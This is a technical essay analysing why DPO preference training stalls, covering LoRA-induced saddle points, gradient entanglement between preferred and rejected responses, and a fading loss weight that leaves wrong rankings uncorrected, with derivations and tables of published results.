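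High token probabilities weaken part of the gradient, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability. But at the first token where two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, so the normalising term cancels from the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities, just as it does for whole responses. The gradient of that gap is +1 on one token's logit and −1 on the other's, whatever their probabilities.

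A real network can't set its logits freely, because one set of parameters produces all of them. This is harmless in a log-linear policy, where the logits are linear in the parameters. A deep network's logits are nonlinear in its parameters, and Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have critical points that aren't optimal.

The Hessian of the DPO loss with respect to the parameters is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the responses' log-probabilities, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The second comes from how those log-probabilities curve as the parameters change, weighted by the slopes of the loss. Only the second part can produce negative curvature at a critical point, so a true saddle point in DPO has to come from the way a neural network turns its parameters into logits. It can occur only where no small change of the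 parameters moves the logits in a direction that lowers the loss to first order.

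## How a neural network can create saddle points and weak gradients

When each response has its own logit, the DPO loss is convex in those logits, so a saddle point can arise only from the way a network turns its parameters into response probabilities. To look for one, write g for the gradient of the margin, ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x). The gradient of the loss for one pair is then −βsg. Both s and g depend on the parameters, and the derivative of s is −βs(1 − s)g, so differentiating again gives

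∇²L = β²s(1 − s) ggᵀ − βs ∇²Δ

Here ggᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of g, and ∇²Δ is the Hessian of the margin. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) contains the same derivation.

### Which part of the Hessian can bend downwards

The slope term, β²s(1 − s)ggᵀ, never makes the loss curve downwards, because its contribution along a unit vector v is β²s(1 − s)(g · v)², which is zero or positive. The bending term, −βs∇²Δ, can contribute curvature of either sign. With β = 0.1, the slope term's factor is 0.0025 at the start of training and the bending term's is 0.05. Both factors shrink as the margin grows, as *LSC-DPO* (2026) points out, so the curvature shrinks along with the gradient.

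For a log-linear policy, the margin is linear in the parameters, so its Hessian is zero, as *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives, and only the slope term remains. A neural network has both the slope term and the bending term. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) needs the inverse of the loss Hessian to estimate how strongly each preference pair influences a trained model. It uses the exact matrix for a log-linear model with 20 parameters. For neural networks, it keeps the slope term, estimated from 1,000 pairs, and drops the bending term, which would require the Hessian of every margin. This shortcut, the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, is reasonable for estimating influence but can't be used to find saddle points, because the approximate matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue.

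If g = 0 at a finite margin, the parameters are at a critical point of the loss for that pair. The slope term is also zero, so the Hessian is −βs∇²Δ. If this matrix has no zero eigenvalues, the loss has a local minimum when the margin has a local maximum, and a saddle point when the margin curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

With several pairs, the average gradient can also be zero because the pairs' nonzero gradients cancel. The slope terms then add upward curvature, and whether any direction still curves downward depends on the bending terms. When the same pair appears once in each order and Δ = 0, the two bending terms cancel, so every direction curves upward or is flat. The bending terms of unrelated pairs need not cancel, so a point where those pairs' gradients cancel could be a minimum in one network and a saddle point in another.

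### A saddle point made from two factors

Suppose the margin is the product of two trainable parameters, Δ = ab. The gradient of the loss is −βs(b, a). Because β and s are positive, it is zero only at a = b = 0. The margin there is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the Hessian is

−(β/2) × [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are β/2 and −β/2, so the origin is a strict saddle point. For β = 0.1:

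| Position (a, b) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.693 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.644 | (−0.048, −0.048) |
| (1, −1) | 0.744 | (0.052, −0.052) |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | (0, −0.05) |

The loss falls when a and b grow with the same sign and rises when they grow with opposite signs. If the optimiser trained the product ab directly as one parameter c, the slope at c = 0 would be −β/2 and the loss would have no critical point. Splitting c into two factors creates the saddle point.

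The example is the smallest possible case of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA leaves each chosen weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is the rank of the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable entries instead of about 16.8 million.

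Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. By the chain rule, B has gradient GAᵀ and A has gradient BᵀG. If both factors are zero, both gradients are zero whatever the data. When the factors are small, the loss changes by roughly the sum of the products of matching entries in G and BA. Flipping the sign of B reverses this change, so if G isn't zero, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian there come in pairs, plus and minus each nonzero singular value of G. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions. In the ab example, G is the single number −β/2.

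### Why the usual LoRA start avoids it

Engineers normally fill A with small random numbers and set B to zero. The product BA is still zero, so the model starts out identical to the reference model and the loss is 0.693, as at the saddle point. But the gradient for B is GAᵀ, which is generally not zero. The last row of the table shows a small example, with a = 1 and b = 0. The first step changes b, which makes the gradient for a nonzero too.

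Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-LoRA*, state that training halts at a saddle point if both factors start at zero. Their analysis otherwise favours small initial factors, and a random A can make the size of early changes in a layer's output depend on the width of the model. Their method therefore starts with a random A but shrinks it at every step until its average norm is no larger than B's. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, studied a simple matrix loss, the squared trace of W₀ − BA, in the limit of very small steps. They proved that training stays at zero if both factors start there. With one random factor, it reaches zero loss at every rank, provided that the trace of W₀ is nonzero.

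The distance between the usual starting point and the saddle point depends on the size of the random numbers in A. Wu and colleagues give a common choice, entries with variance 1/n, which makes each row of A about one unit long, so training does not start very close to the saddle point. It does when A is much smaller. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) identifies an "escape saddle" phase in this case for matrix factorisation, in which the adapter's weights stay small at first and then gradually grow. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) finds a similar structure in a model whose target depends on one direction of the input. Early in training, two quantities evolve at the rates (q ± √(q² + 4p²))/2, where p and q are constants of the problem. Whenever p is nonzero, one rate is positive and the other negative. When q = 0, the rates are ±p, the same pattern as in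 the ab example.

LoRA still has a milder slowdown with the usual initialization, in which only B is zero. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the gradient for A then vanishes at first, and that LoRA converges more slowly than full fine-tuning, particularly at small learning rates. This slow start is a plateau, since B has a usable gradient from the first step. Starting with both factors nonzero speeds up training but can make it unstable.

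### Other critical points in adapters and deep networks

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, a critical point with downward curvature in some direction. In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) studied the remaining critical points, which have no downward curvature. They assumed that the best solution has low rank and that the loss, as a function of the full matrix, has upward curvature within fixed bounds around that solution. Under these assumptions, each remaining critical point is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses the adapter's full rank and lies far from the best one. They argue that starting the product of the adapter's matrices at zero and using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keep training away from the bad solutions.

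Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* that every critical point without downward curvature is a global minimum if the adapter's rank is more than (κ − 1)² times that of the best solution. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature along the relevant low-rank directions. The condition requires more than 4 times the best solution's rank when κ is 3, and more than 64 times when κ is 9.

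Both papers study supervised losses, and their assumptions fit DPO less well. The slope term of a single preference pair adds upward curvature in only one direction, g, so the pairs together must cover every relevant direction. With one-sided labels, that curvature also shrinks as the margins widen. The results suggest that bad critical points in LoRA can be avoided, but applying them to DPO requires a separate check of the curvature.

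Weight decay can turn the saddle point at zero into a minimum. Adding a penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the ab example raises both eigenvalues by λ, so they become λ + β/2 and λ − β/2. The origin is a saddle point when λ is below β/2 (0.05 for β = 0.1) and a minimum when λ is above it. In this example, the minimum is also the global minimum of the penalised loss, but a minimum at zero isn't always global. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, proved that for every rank of at least 2 and every positive amount of weight decay, some smooth loss has a strict local minimum at zero factors that is not global. They also proved that after a tiny generic change to the penalty, no critical point uses the adapter's full rank once that rank is high enough. This second result doesn't show which critical points are saddle points and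 which are minima.

A saddle point is harder to recognise when more than two factors are multiplied together. If Δ = abc, the gradient and every second derivative are zero at the origin. The loss still falls when all three parameters become positive together and rises when all three become negative, so the origin is a saddle point, but not a strict one. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) describes the same degeneracy in deep networks that start with very small weights, where the Hessian at the origin need not have a negative eigenvalue. A pre-trained language model's weights are no longer in that region, and LoRA uses only two factors for each matrix, so the case matters mainly because it shows that a Hessian without negative eigenvalues doesn't rule out a saddle point.

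### When both responses are likely token by token

These saddle points don't depend on how likely the two responses are, but high token probabilities weaken part of the gradient. For a token with probability 0.99, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits at its position has a length between 0.010 and 0.014, depending on how the other tokens share the remaining 0.01. For a token with probability 0.1, the length is at least 0.9.

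The token where two responses first differ is an exception. There, the gradient of the log-probability gap is always +1 on one logit and −1 on the other, so its length is 1.41.

If two 200-token responses differ from the first token on and every later token has probability 0.99, the 398 later tokens together contribute at most 4% of the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits. The first token position, where the responses split, contributes the rest. If the later tokens had probability 0.8 instead, the first position's share would be between 6% and 11%. High confidence after the split therefore concentrates the training signal at the first position without removing it. The shares can be different for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, because small gradients from many tokens may add up or cancel.

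Supervised training lacks this protection because it has no competing token to subtract. Zhang and colleagues show that when a model gives one option probability 1 − ε, the softmax part of the curvature is at most 2ε − ε², or about 0.02 when that probability is 0.99. They also used cross-entropy to train a small language model, MPNet-base, on equally large sets of easy, intermediate and borderline examples from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The easy examples, on which the model was already confident, gave the lowest validation accuracy. The same loss of curvature doesn't occur in DPO at the token where the two responses diverge, because the slope term there doesn't contain the token probabilities.

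### Near-synonyms and near-identical responses

The gradient can also be weak when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar output embeddings. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the last hidden state h (a vector summarising the text so far) and the token's output embedding u. At the first token where the two responses differ, the log-probability gap between the preferred token w and the rejected token l is (u_w − u_l) · h, so its gradient with respect to h is u_w − u_l. If the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, this difference has length 1.41. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, as it might be for near-synonyms, the length is 0.14, which makes the gradient reaching every earlier layer ten times weaker.

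The output embeddings are unaffected, because the preferred token's embedding still receives +h and the dispreferred token's still receives −h. But if the engineer has frozen the output embeddings, which is possible with LoRA, the whole update for that token has to pass through the small difference.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the equivalent for whole responses. In a model where each response has a fixed feature vector, the gradient for a pair is −βs multiplied by the difference between the two feature vectors. When the responses are similar, this difference is small, so the gradient is weak and the loss has a plateau. If the feature vectors are identical, the gradient is zero and the loss for that pair is 0.693 at every setting of the parameters. These are critical points, but no direction lowers the loss, so a better optimiser could not help. The engineer would have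 to change the data or let the features adapt.

### How much the preferred response can still gain

Probabilities also cannot exceed 1. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses each have probability 0.5. The preferred response's log-probability can rise from −0.69 to 0, a gain of 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Reducing the loss to 0.1 with β = 0.1 requires a margin of 22.5, so the dispreferred response's log-probability must fall by at least 21.8, which takes its probability from 0.5 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

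| Preferred response at the start | Its probability | Largest possible gain | Smallest fall in the dispreferred response for a margin of 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 21.8 |
| 200 tokens at 0.99 each | 0.13 | 2.0 | 20.5 |
| 200 tokens at 0.8 each | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 44.6 | None |

A larger β reduces the required margin. At β = 0.5, the margin is 4.5, and the dispreferred response in the first row would have to fall by only 3.8.

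This ceiling is the closest thing to a sound basis for Feng and colleagues' observation. A response that is already likely can't gain much probability, and the gradient of its log-probability shrinks as its probability approaches 1. But the gradient of the dispreferred response's log-probability doesn't shrink with it, and the loss keeps falling. An engineer who tracked only the preferred response would see a stall, even though there was no saddle point or plateau. Ordinary long responses are much further below the ceiling than short ones, so there must be another cause when their probability fails to rise.

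### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, looked for that cause in the overlap between the two responses' gradients. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and C for ηβs, with η the step size. For a small step of gradient descent on one pair,

change in log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

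change in log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product g_w · g_l. Yuan and colleagues named this gradient entanglement. The preferred response's formula has the same bracket as the one Jian and colleagues later used for probabilities. Three outcomes are possible:

| Size of g_w · g_l | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
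|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g_w‖² but below ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖g_l‖² but below ‖g_w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

For example, let g_w have length 1 and g_l length 2. At a cosine similarity of 0.4, the inner product is 0.8, so the preferred response changes by +0.2C and the dispreferred one by −3.2C. At a similarity of 0.8, the changes are −0.6C and −2.4C. The preferred response's change becomes negative once the similarity exceeds 0.5, the ratio of g_w's length to g_l's.

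In every case the margin grows by C‖g_w − g_l‖², so entanglement alone creates neither a saddle point nor a plateau. At the turning point, where g_w · g_l = ‖g_w‖², the probability of the preferred response does not change to first order, but the loss continues to fall. A plateau appears only if the two gradients become nearly equal in direction and length, and an exact critical point occurs only if g_w = g_l.

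#### Where the overlap comes from

Yuan and colleagues first analyzed a case without harmful overlap. The responses are single tokens, only the output layer is trainable, and the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, including both responses. The inner product of the two gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, and each gradient has squared length (M − 1)‖h‖²/M, so the preferred token's probability rises and the dispreferred token's falls. The squared length of g_w − g_l is 2‖h‖² for any M, so the margin's gradient is as large when the two tokens have probability 0.5 each as when they have 0.01.

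They then considered responses that differ by one token in the middle. Their calculation treats the logits at matching positions in the two responses as shared. Nothing changes before the differing token. At that token, the preferred response's log-probability rises in proportion to 1 + p_l − p_w, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the two competing tokens (the paper's appendix gives them in this order, but its main text swaps them). If the two tokens are equally likely, this factor is 1, regardless of how high or low their probability is.

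Shared words after the differing token become less likely if they were more probable after the preferred beginning than after the dispreferred one. For example, with only two possible tokens, a shared word might have probability 0.9 after the preferred beginning and 0.8 after the dispreferred one. Its log-probability then changes by −0.02, so about 50 such words would offset a gain of 1 on the same scale. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.16, and seven words are enough. In this simplified model, confident predictions weaken the harmful effect.

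#### What the experiments found

In their larger experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They trained each model with LoRA adapters of rank 64 for one pass through the data, with β = 0.1 for DPO. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall, with a larger drop for the dispreferred response. Methods that add a separate reward for the preferred response, such as CPO and DPOP, raised its log-probability. This fits the analysis, because the added term gives g_w more weight relative to g_l.

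A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets and varied how much text the preferred and rejected answers shared. The answers differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred answer's log-probability rose when the answer was that single word, fell when the word "sentiment" followed, and fell further with a longer shared ending. The cosine similarity of the two answers' gradients was negative for single words and increased with the length of the ending. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for the differing words, while their similarity was close to 1 for some identical words.

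The order of these results supports the account, but the numbers don't fully fit it. In both cases with a shared ending, the probability of the preferred response fell even though the measured overlap stayed below the level at which the fall should begin. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. Interference between pairs, which the single-pair formulas leave out, is another possible explanation.

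The closest thing to an independent replication is Jian and colleagues' run with Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in which the bracketed term did turn negative as the preferred response began to decline. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) uses Yuan and colleagues' general form for such losses in its own analysis but does not repeat their experiments.

#### Two proposed fixes

Yuan and colleagues proposed two remedies but tested neither. Normalized Preference Optimization divides g_w and g_l by their lengths before subtracting them. To first order, this prevents the preferred response's probability from falling and the dispreferred response's from rising. But it can also make training stall in a new way. If g_l points in the same direction as g_w and is twice as long, the normalised gradients cancel and the update is zero, even though ordinary DPO would still widen the margin.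 The parameters would then be stuck at a point that isn't a critical point of the DPO loss.

Sparse Preference Optimization learns a mask that selects the tokens on which the two responses differ, with a penalty for selecting too many. In the sentiment task, the mask would ideally keep "positive" and "negative" and ignore the shared ending. This addresses the overlap directly, but the mask has to be learned along with the model, and a poor mask could discard tokens that distinguish the preferred response.

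## Stalls caused by a fading loss weight

A pair stalls when the gradients of its two responses nearly coincide, making their difference g small. The pair's gradient, −βsg, also contains the loss weight s = σ(−βΔ), which can stall training by itself, without a saddle point. The weight falls as the margin Δ grows, regardless of which response is now more probable. With β = 0.1, every pair with a margin of 50 has a weight of 0.007. The preferred response is far ahead in some of these pairs, but in others it started more than 50 nats behind and still trails, so training has almost stopped while the ranking is still wrong.

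### The cost of correcting a ranking

Let D be the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the dispreferred response:

D = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

If D is positive, the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The trained model's gap in favour of the preferred response is Δ − D, so the ranking flips when the margin Δ reaches D. At that point the weight is σ(−βD) and the loss is −log σ(βD), or log(1 + e^(−βD)).

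To estimate how long this takes, treat gradient descent as continuous motion. The parameters move at the rate βsg, so the margin grows at the rate βs‖g‖². Suppose ‖g‖² has a constant value G, as in the tabular model, where G = 2. A pair that starts at Δ = 0 then satisfies, after time t,

e^(βΔ) + βΔ = 1 + β²Gt

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the same equation in different notation. The exponential term soon dominates, so the margin grows only as the logarithm of training time. The flip happens at t = (e^(βD) + βD − 1)/(β²G). If the weight stayed at 1/2, it would happen at t = 2D/(βG). The last column of the table gives the ratio of the first time to the second for β = 0.1.

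| D (nats) | Weight at the flip | Loss at the flip | Slowdown from fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 15 times |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1,100 times |

Fading hardly matters for small errors, but it makes large ones practically impossible to correct. A smaller β delays the fading, but it also shrinks every gradient from the start. For a fixed step size, the formula gives the fastest flip at β = 2/D. This is 0.1 for an error of 20 nats and 0.02 for an error of 100, so no single β is best for a dataset that contains both.

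Real training shows the same slowing. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium through 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability gap between preferred and dispreferred responses widened from 11.7 nats after the first pass to 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. Growth averaged about 0.43 nats per pass up to pass 100 and 0.08 after that. Xu and colleagues fitted one constant for each dataset size and report that larger models then also follow the logarithmic form. They expect the Adam optimiser to change the speed of this growth but not its general shape.

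### Likely responses are easier to correct

Feng and colleagues expected trouble when the model already finds both responses likely. If "likely" refers to whole responses, a fading weight causes less trouble in this case. If each response has a probability of at least 0.1 under the reference model, the dispreferred one has a probability of at most 0.9, so D is at most log 9, or 2.2 nats. With β = 0.1, the weight is then at least 0.44 when the ranking flips. If the lower limit is 0.01 instead, D is at most 4.6 and the weight at the flip is at least 0.39.

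Two responses can differ widely in log-probability even when the model assigns high probability to their tokens. Two 200-token responses that average 0.9 and 0.8 per token differ by 24 nats. Length matters even more. At 0.8 per token, the log-probability of a 300-token response is 62 nats lower than that of a 20-token response. If annotators prefer the longer response, training has to close the whole 62-nat gap before the model ranks the pair correctly, even though the per-token probability is the same for both responses.

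### How often training corrects a ranking

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens. It defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. The "reward accuracy" that developers often report for DPO only requires Δ to be positive, so a pair with D = 50 and Δ = 10 counts as correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy.

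They prove in their theorem on flipping that the model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss is at most −log σ(βD). This holds because the loss falls steadily as Δ grows and the ranking is correct once Δ reaches D. The average loss can therefore be low even when many rankings are wrong. At D = 50, the model still ranks the dispreferred response higher at a loss of 0.01, even though that loss looks like near-perfect learning.

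#### The training runs

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers, with three random seeds for each model. They followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they present in most detail, the loss fell throughout, but training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until long after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs a trained model ranked correctly were mostly those its reference model had already ranked correctly.

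These results are consistent with a fading weight, but they don't rule out other causes. Training that stops at the lowest validation loss may be too short to make large corrections, even at full weight. The paper's examples of hard pairs also suggest another cause. The examples come from Pythia 2.8B, and their losses are averages over the three seeds at the point of lowest validation loss. Since the loss L equals −log(1 − s), the weight s is 1 − e^(−L).

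| Prompt | D (nats) | Loss | Weight implied by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable VPN services | 457.6 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Bath toys for children | 423.4 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Whether brainwashing is real | 418.7 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All three losses are above the starting value of 0.693, which means the margin had typically become negative. The weights had risen instead of fading, and the model had moved further towards the dispreferred response. In the first example, annotators preferred a long paragraph of advice to "You're welcome."

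Interference between pairs could explain this. Xu and colleagues show that with N pairs, the margin of pair j grows at the rate

(β/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The term with i = j always helps, but other pairs reduce the margin if their gradients point the other way. If many preferred responses are short, for example, training on them could make long responses less probable. An engineer can distinguish these cases by recording the weight s for pairs still wrongly ranked. Weights near zero indicate fading, while weights near or above 1/2 suggest interference, weak gradients or too little training.

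#### Released models

Chen and colleagues also tested models that other developers had released in 2023 and early 2024. For comparison, they computed the ranking accuracy of an ideal model that fits the annotators' preferences perfectly under the DPO or RLHF objective. This accuracy depends on β, so they used five values between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the median, with the range in brackets, on pairs from the AlpacaFarm validation set. Length-normalised accuracy compares responses by the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

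| Model | Accuracy, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised | Accuracy, whole response | Ideal, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

DPO hardly changed the ranking accuracy of Zephyr and Tulu. Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy went from 54.5% to 54.3%, and Tulu's went from 53.2% to 53.4%. But Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained with RLHF rather than DPO, so a fading DPO weight can't explain their equally low accuracy.

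The ideal figures are also probably too high. Four annotators judged each pair, and when all four agreed, the calculation treated the true agreement as 99.9%. With β = 0.1, that allows the ideal model to correct errors of up to 69 nats. A unanimous vote is quite possible even if only 80% of people prefer the response, which would lower the limit to 14 nats.

Newer measurements still find many wrong rankings. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI judgements. Even the version already trained on preferences with SimPO favoured the dispreferred response in about 45% of pairs. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats.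 With β = 0.1, the loss weight on a pair with an error of that size has fallen to 0.009 by the time the ranking is corrected, so large errors are common enough for fading to matter. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and these figures describe models before a further round of DPO, so they show how much there is to correct but not how much of it DPO corrects.

### The region where the loss falls and the ranking stays wrong

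Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" (0 < Δ < D in the notation used here), in which the model has improved on the reference but still favours the dispreferred response. They argue that training can get stuck there because the weight shrinks as the model approaches the correct ranking. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call the same effect premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, D is 3 and the model has closed 2 of the 3 nats, so the weight is 0.12. With the more usual β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.45.

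Yang and colleagues' claim that the gradient is small when the reference model is sufficiently wrong is incorrect as stated. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so Δ = 0 and the weight is 1/2 for every pair, however large D is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) likewise reports that, in its own training, a larger quality difference between two responses does not change the first weight. Yang and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this, since no pair is in the undesirable region at step 0 and the proof shows only that the weight is below 1/2 inside that region. The effect of a bad reference model comes later, because it lengthens the distance over which the gradient weakens.

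"Trapped" is also too strong for a single pair. The weight is at least σ(−βD) throughout the region, so the pair leaves in finite time if ‖g‖² doesn't shrink towards zero, though with D = 100 this may take longer than any practical training run. Fading alone also doesn't explain why pairs would get stuck just short of the correct ranking, as Yang and colleagues suggest they do, because the DPO weight falls smoothly through σ(−βD) when the ranking flips and keeps falling afterwards.

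Duanyu Feng, first author of the 2024 paper that introduced the saddle-point explanation, later co-wrote *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025), which instead describes the problem as underfitting. In this account, wrongly ranked pairs get too small a gradient once they have improved on the reference. *FocalPO* (2025) starts from the same finding that DPO rarely corrects such pairs, but takes the opposite approach and focuses training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

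### Constrained Preference Optimization

To keep the weight from fading too early, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization. (It shares the abbreviation CPO with the older method that trains without a reference model.) They add a reward for ranking pairs correctly to the RLHF objective: γ times the average log-probability gap between preferred and dispreferred responses. From the optimum of this new objective they derive a loss with an extra term M:

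L = −log σ(βΔ − M), with M = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x))

In the exact derivation, M depends on the optimal model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues use the reference model's probabilities instead, so M stays fixed during training. The weight becomes σ(M − βΔ), which starts above 1/2 and falls to any given lower value when Δ is M/β nats larger than it would be in DPO.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with each method, and the resulting models' answers were compared on two chat benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

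| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.47% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.09% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.91% | 30.0% |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 26.57% | 32.6% |

On Arena-Hard, the new method's 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the new method's gain over DPO is only 1.5 points.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran both methods on the rest.

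| Data used to worsen the reference | Pairs the reference ranks wrongly | DPO, length-controlled win rate | Constrained method, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

They also tracked the share of pairs in the undesirable region, which rose from zero under both methods. It then fell quickly under the constrained loss, but many pairs stayed there under DPO. This is the best direct evidence that a stronger weight helps wrongly ranked pairs to flip. The evidence on how much a worse reference harms DPO is weaker, because the amount of preference data also shrinks from row to row. DPO's earlier score of 25.09% also came from a different judge model, so it can't be compared directly with the later 17.23%.

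The correction's strength in practice is also unclear. The formula for M uses the probabilities of whole responses. For two 200-token responses with an average probability of 0.8 per token, and with the γ of 0.25 from the experiments, M would be about 10¹⁹. The weight would then stay at 1 for every pair throughout training, making the loss linear in Δ. If the code uses average probabilities per token instead, M is only about 0.6. With β = 0.1, that delays the fading by 6 nats, which would make little difference to a pair with D = 100.

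Another comparison suggests that fading explains only part of the constrained method's gain. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler loss that treats the reference model as neutral wherever it ranks a pair wrongly. This clipping keeps the weight at or above 1/2 until the model being trained ranks the pair correctly, so it should capture most of the benefit if fading is the main obstacle. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.86%, against 33.97% for the constrained method under the same judge. Yet Yuan, Yu and colleagues, who propose the same clipping as a standalone method, report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO. The two results are hard to reconcile without a plain DPO run under the judge Yang and colleagues used for the clipped loss.

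### When the ranking should stay wrong

A stall before the flip can also be the correct result. RLHF deliberately keeps the model close to the reference, so its optimum does not always favour the response that annotators prefer. If a share α of annotators prefer y_w, then according to Chen and colleagues' formula the ideal margin is

Δ* = (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α))

The ranking should flip only if Δ* exceeds D, meaning that the fraction of annotators who prefer the other response is below σ(−βD). This threshold equals the loss weight at the flip. For β = 0.1 and D = 20, the ideal model corrects the ranking only if fewer than 12% of annotators prefer the other response. For D = 100, the threshold falls to about 1 in 22,000.

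For a pair with D = 20, the ideal margin is 11 if 75% of annotators prefer y_w, and the ranking should stay as it is. If 95% prefer y_w, the ideal margin is 29, so a run that stops at 15 has stalled too early. The usual data can't distinguish these cases, because each pair has only one label. Xu and colleagues get the same formula for mislabelled data. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the average margin settles at (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε). With 5% wrong labels and β = 0.1, the average margin is 29 nats, and pairs with larger errors would stay wrong however long training continued.

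Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's optimum can favour the dispreferred response. They criticise DPO because it keeps pushing every margin upwards and its loss curve doesn't show that rankings are still wrong, whereas RLHF makes the trade-off explicit. They calculate that RLHF's optimum would rank 45.5% of their pairs wrongly. That figure assumes the rewards justify an average correction of only 0.20 nats. With β = 0.1, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or annotators who agree 50.5% of the time. If 75% agreed on each pair and the gaps were roughly normally distributed, RLHF's optimum would rank about 37% of the pairs wrongly.

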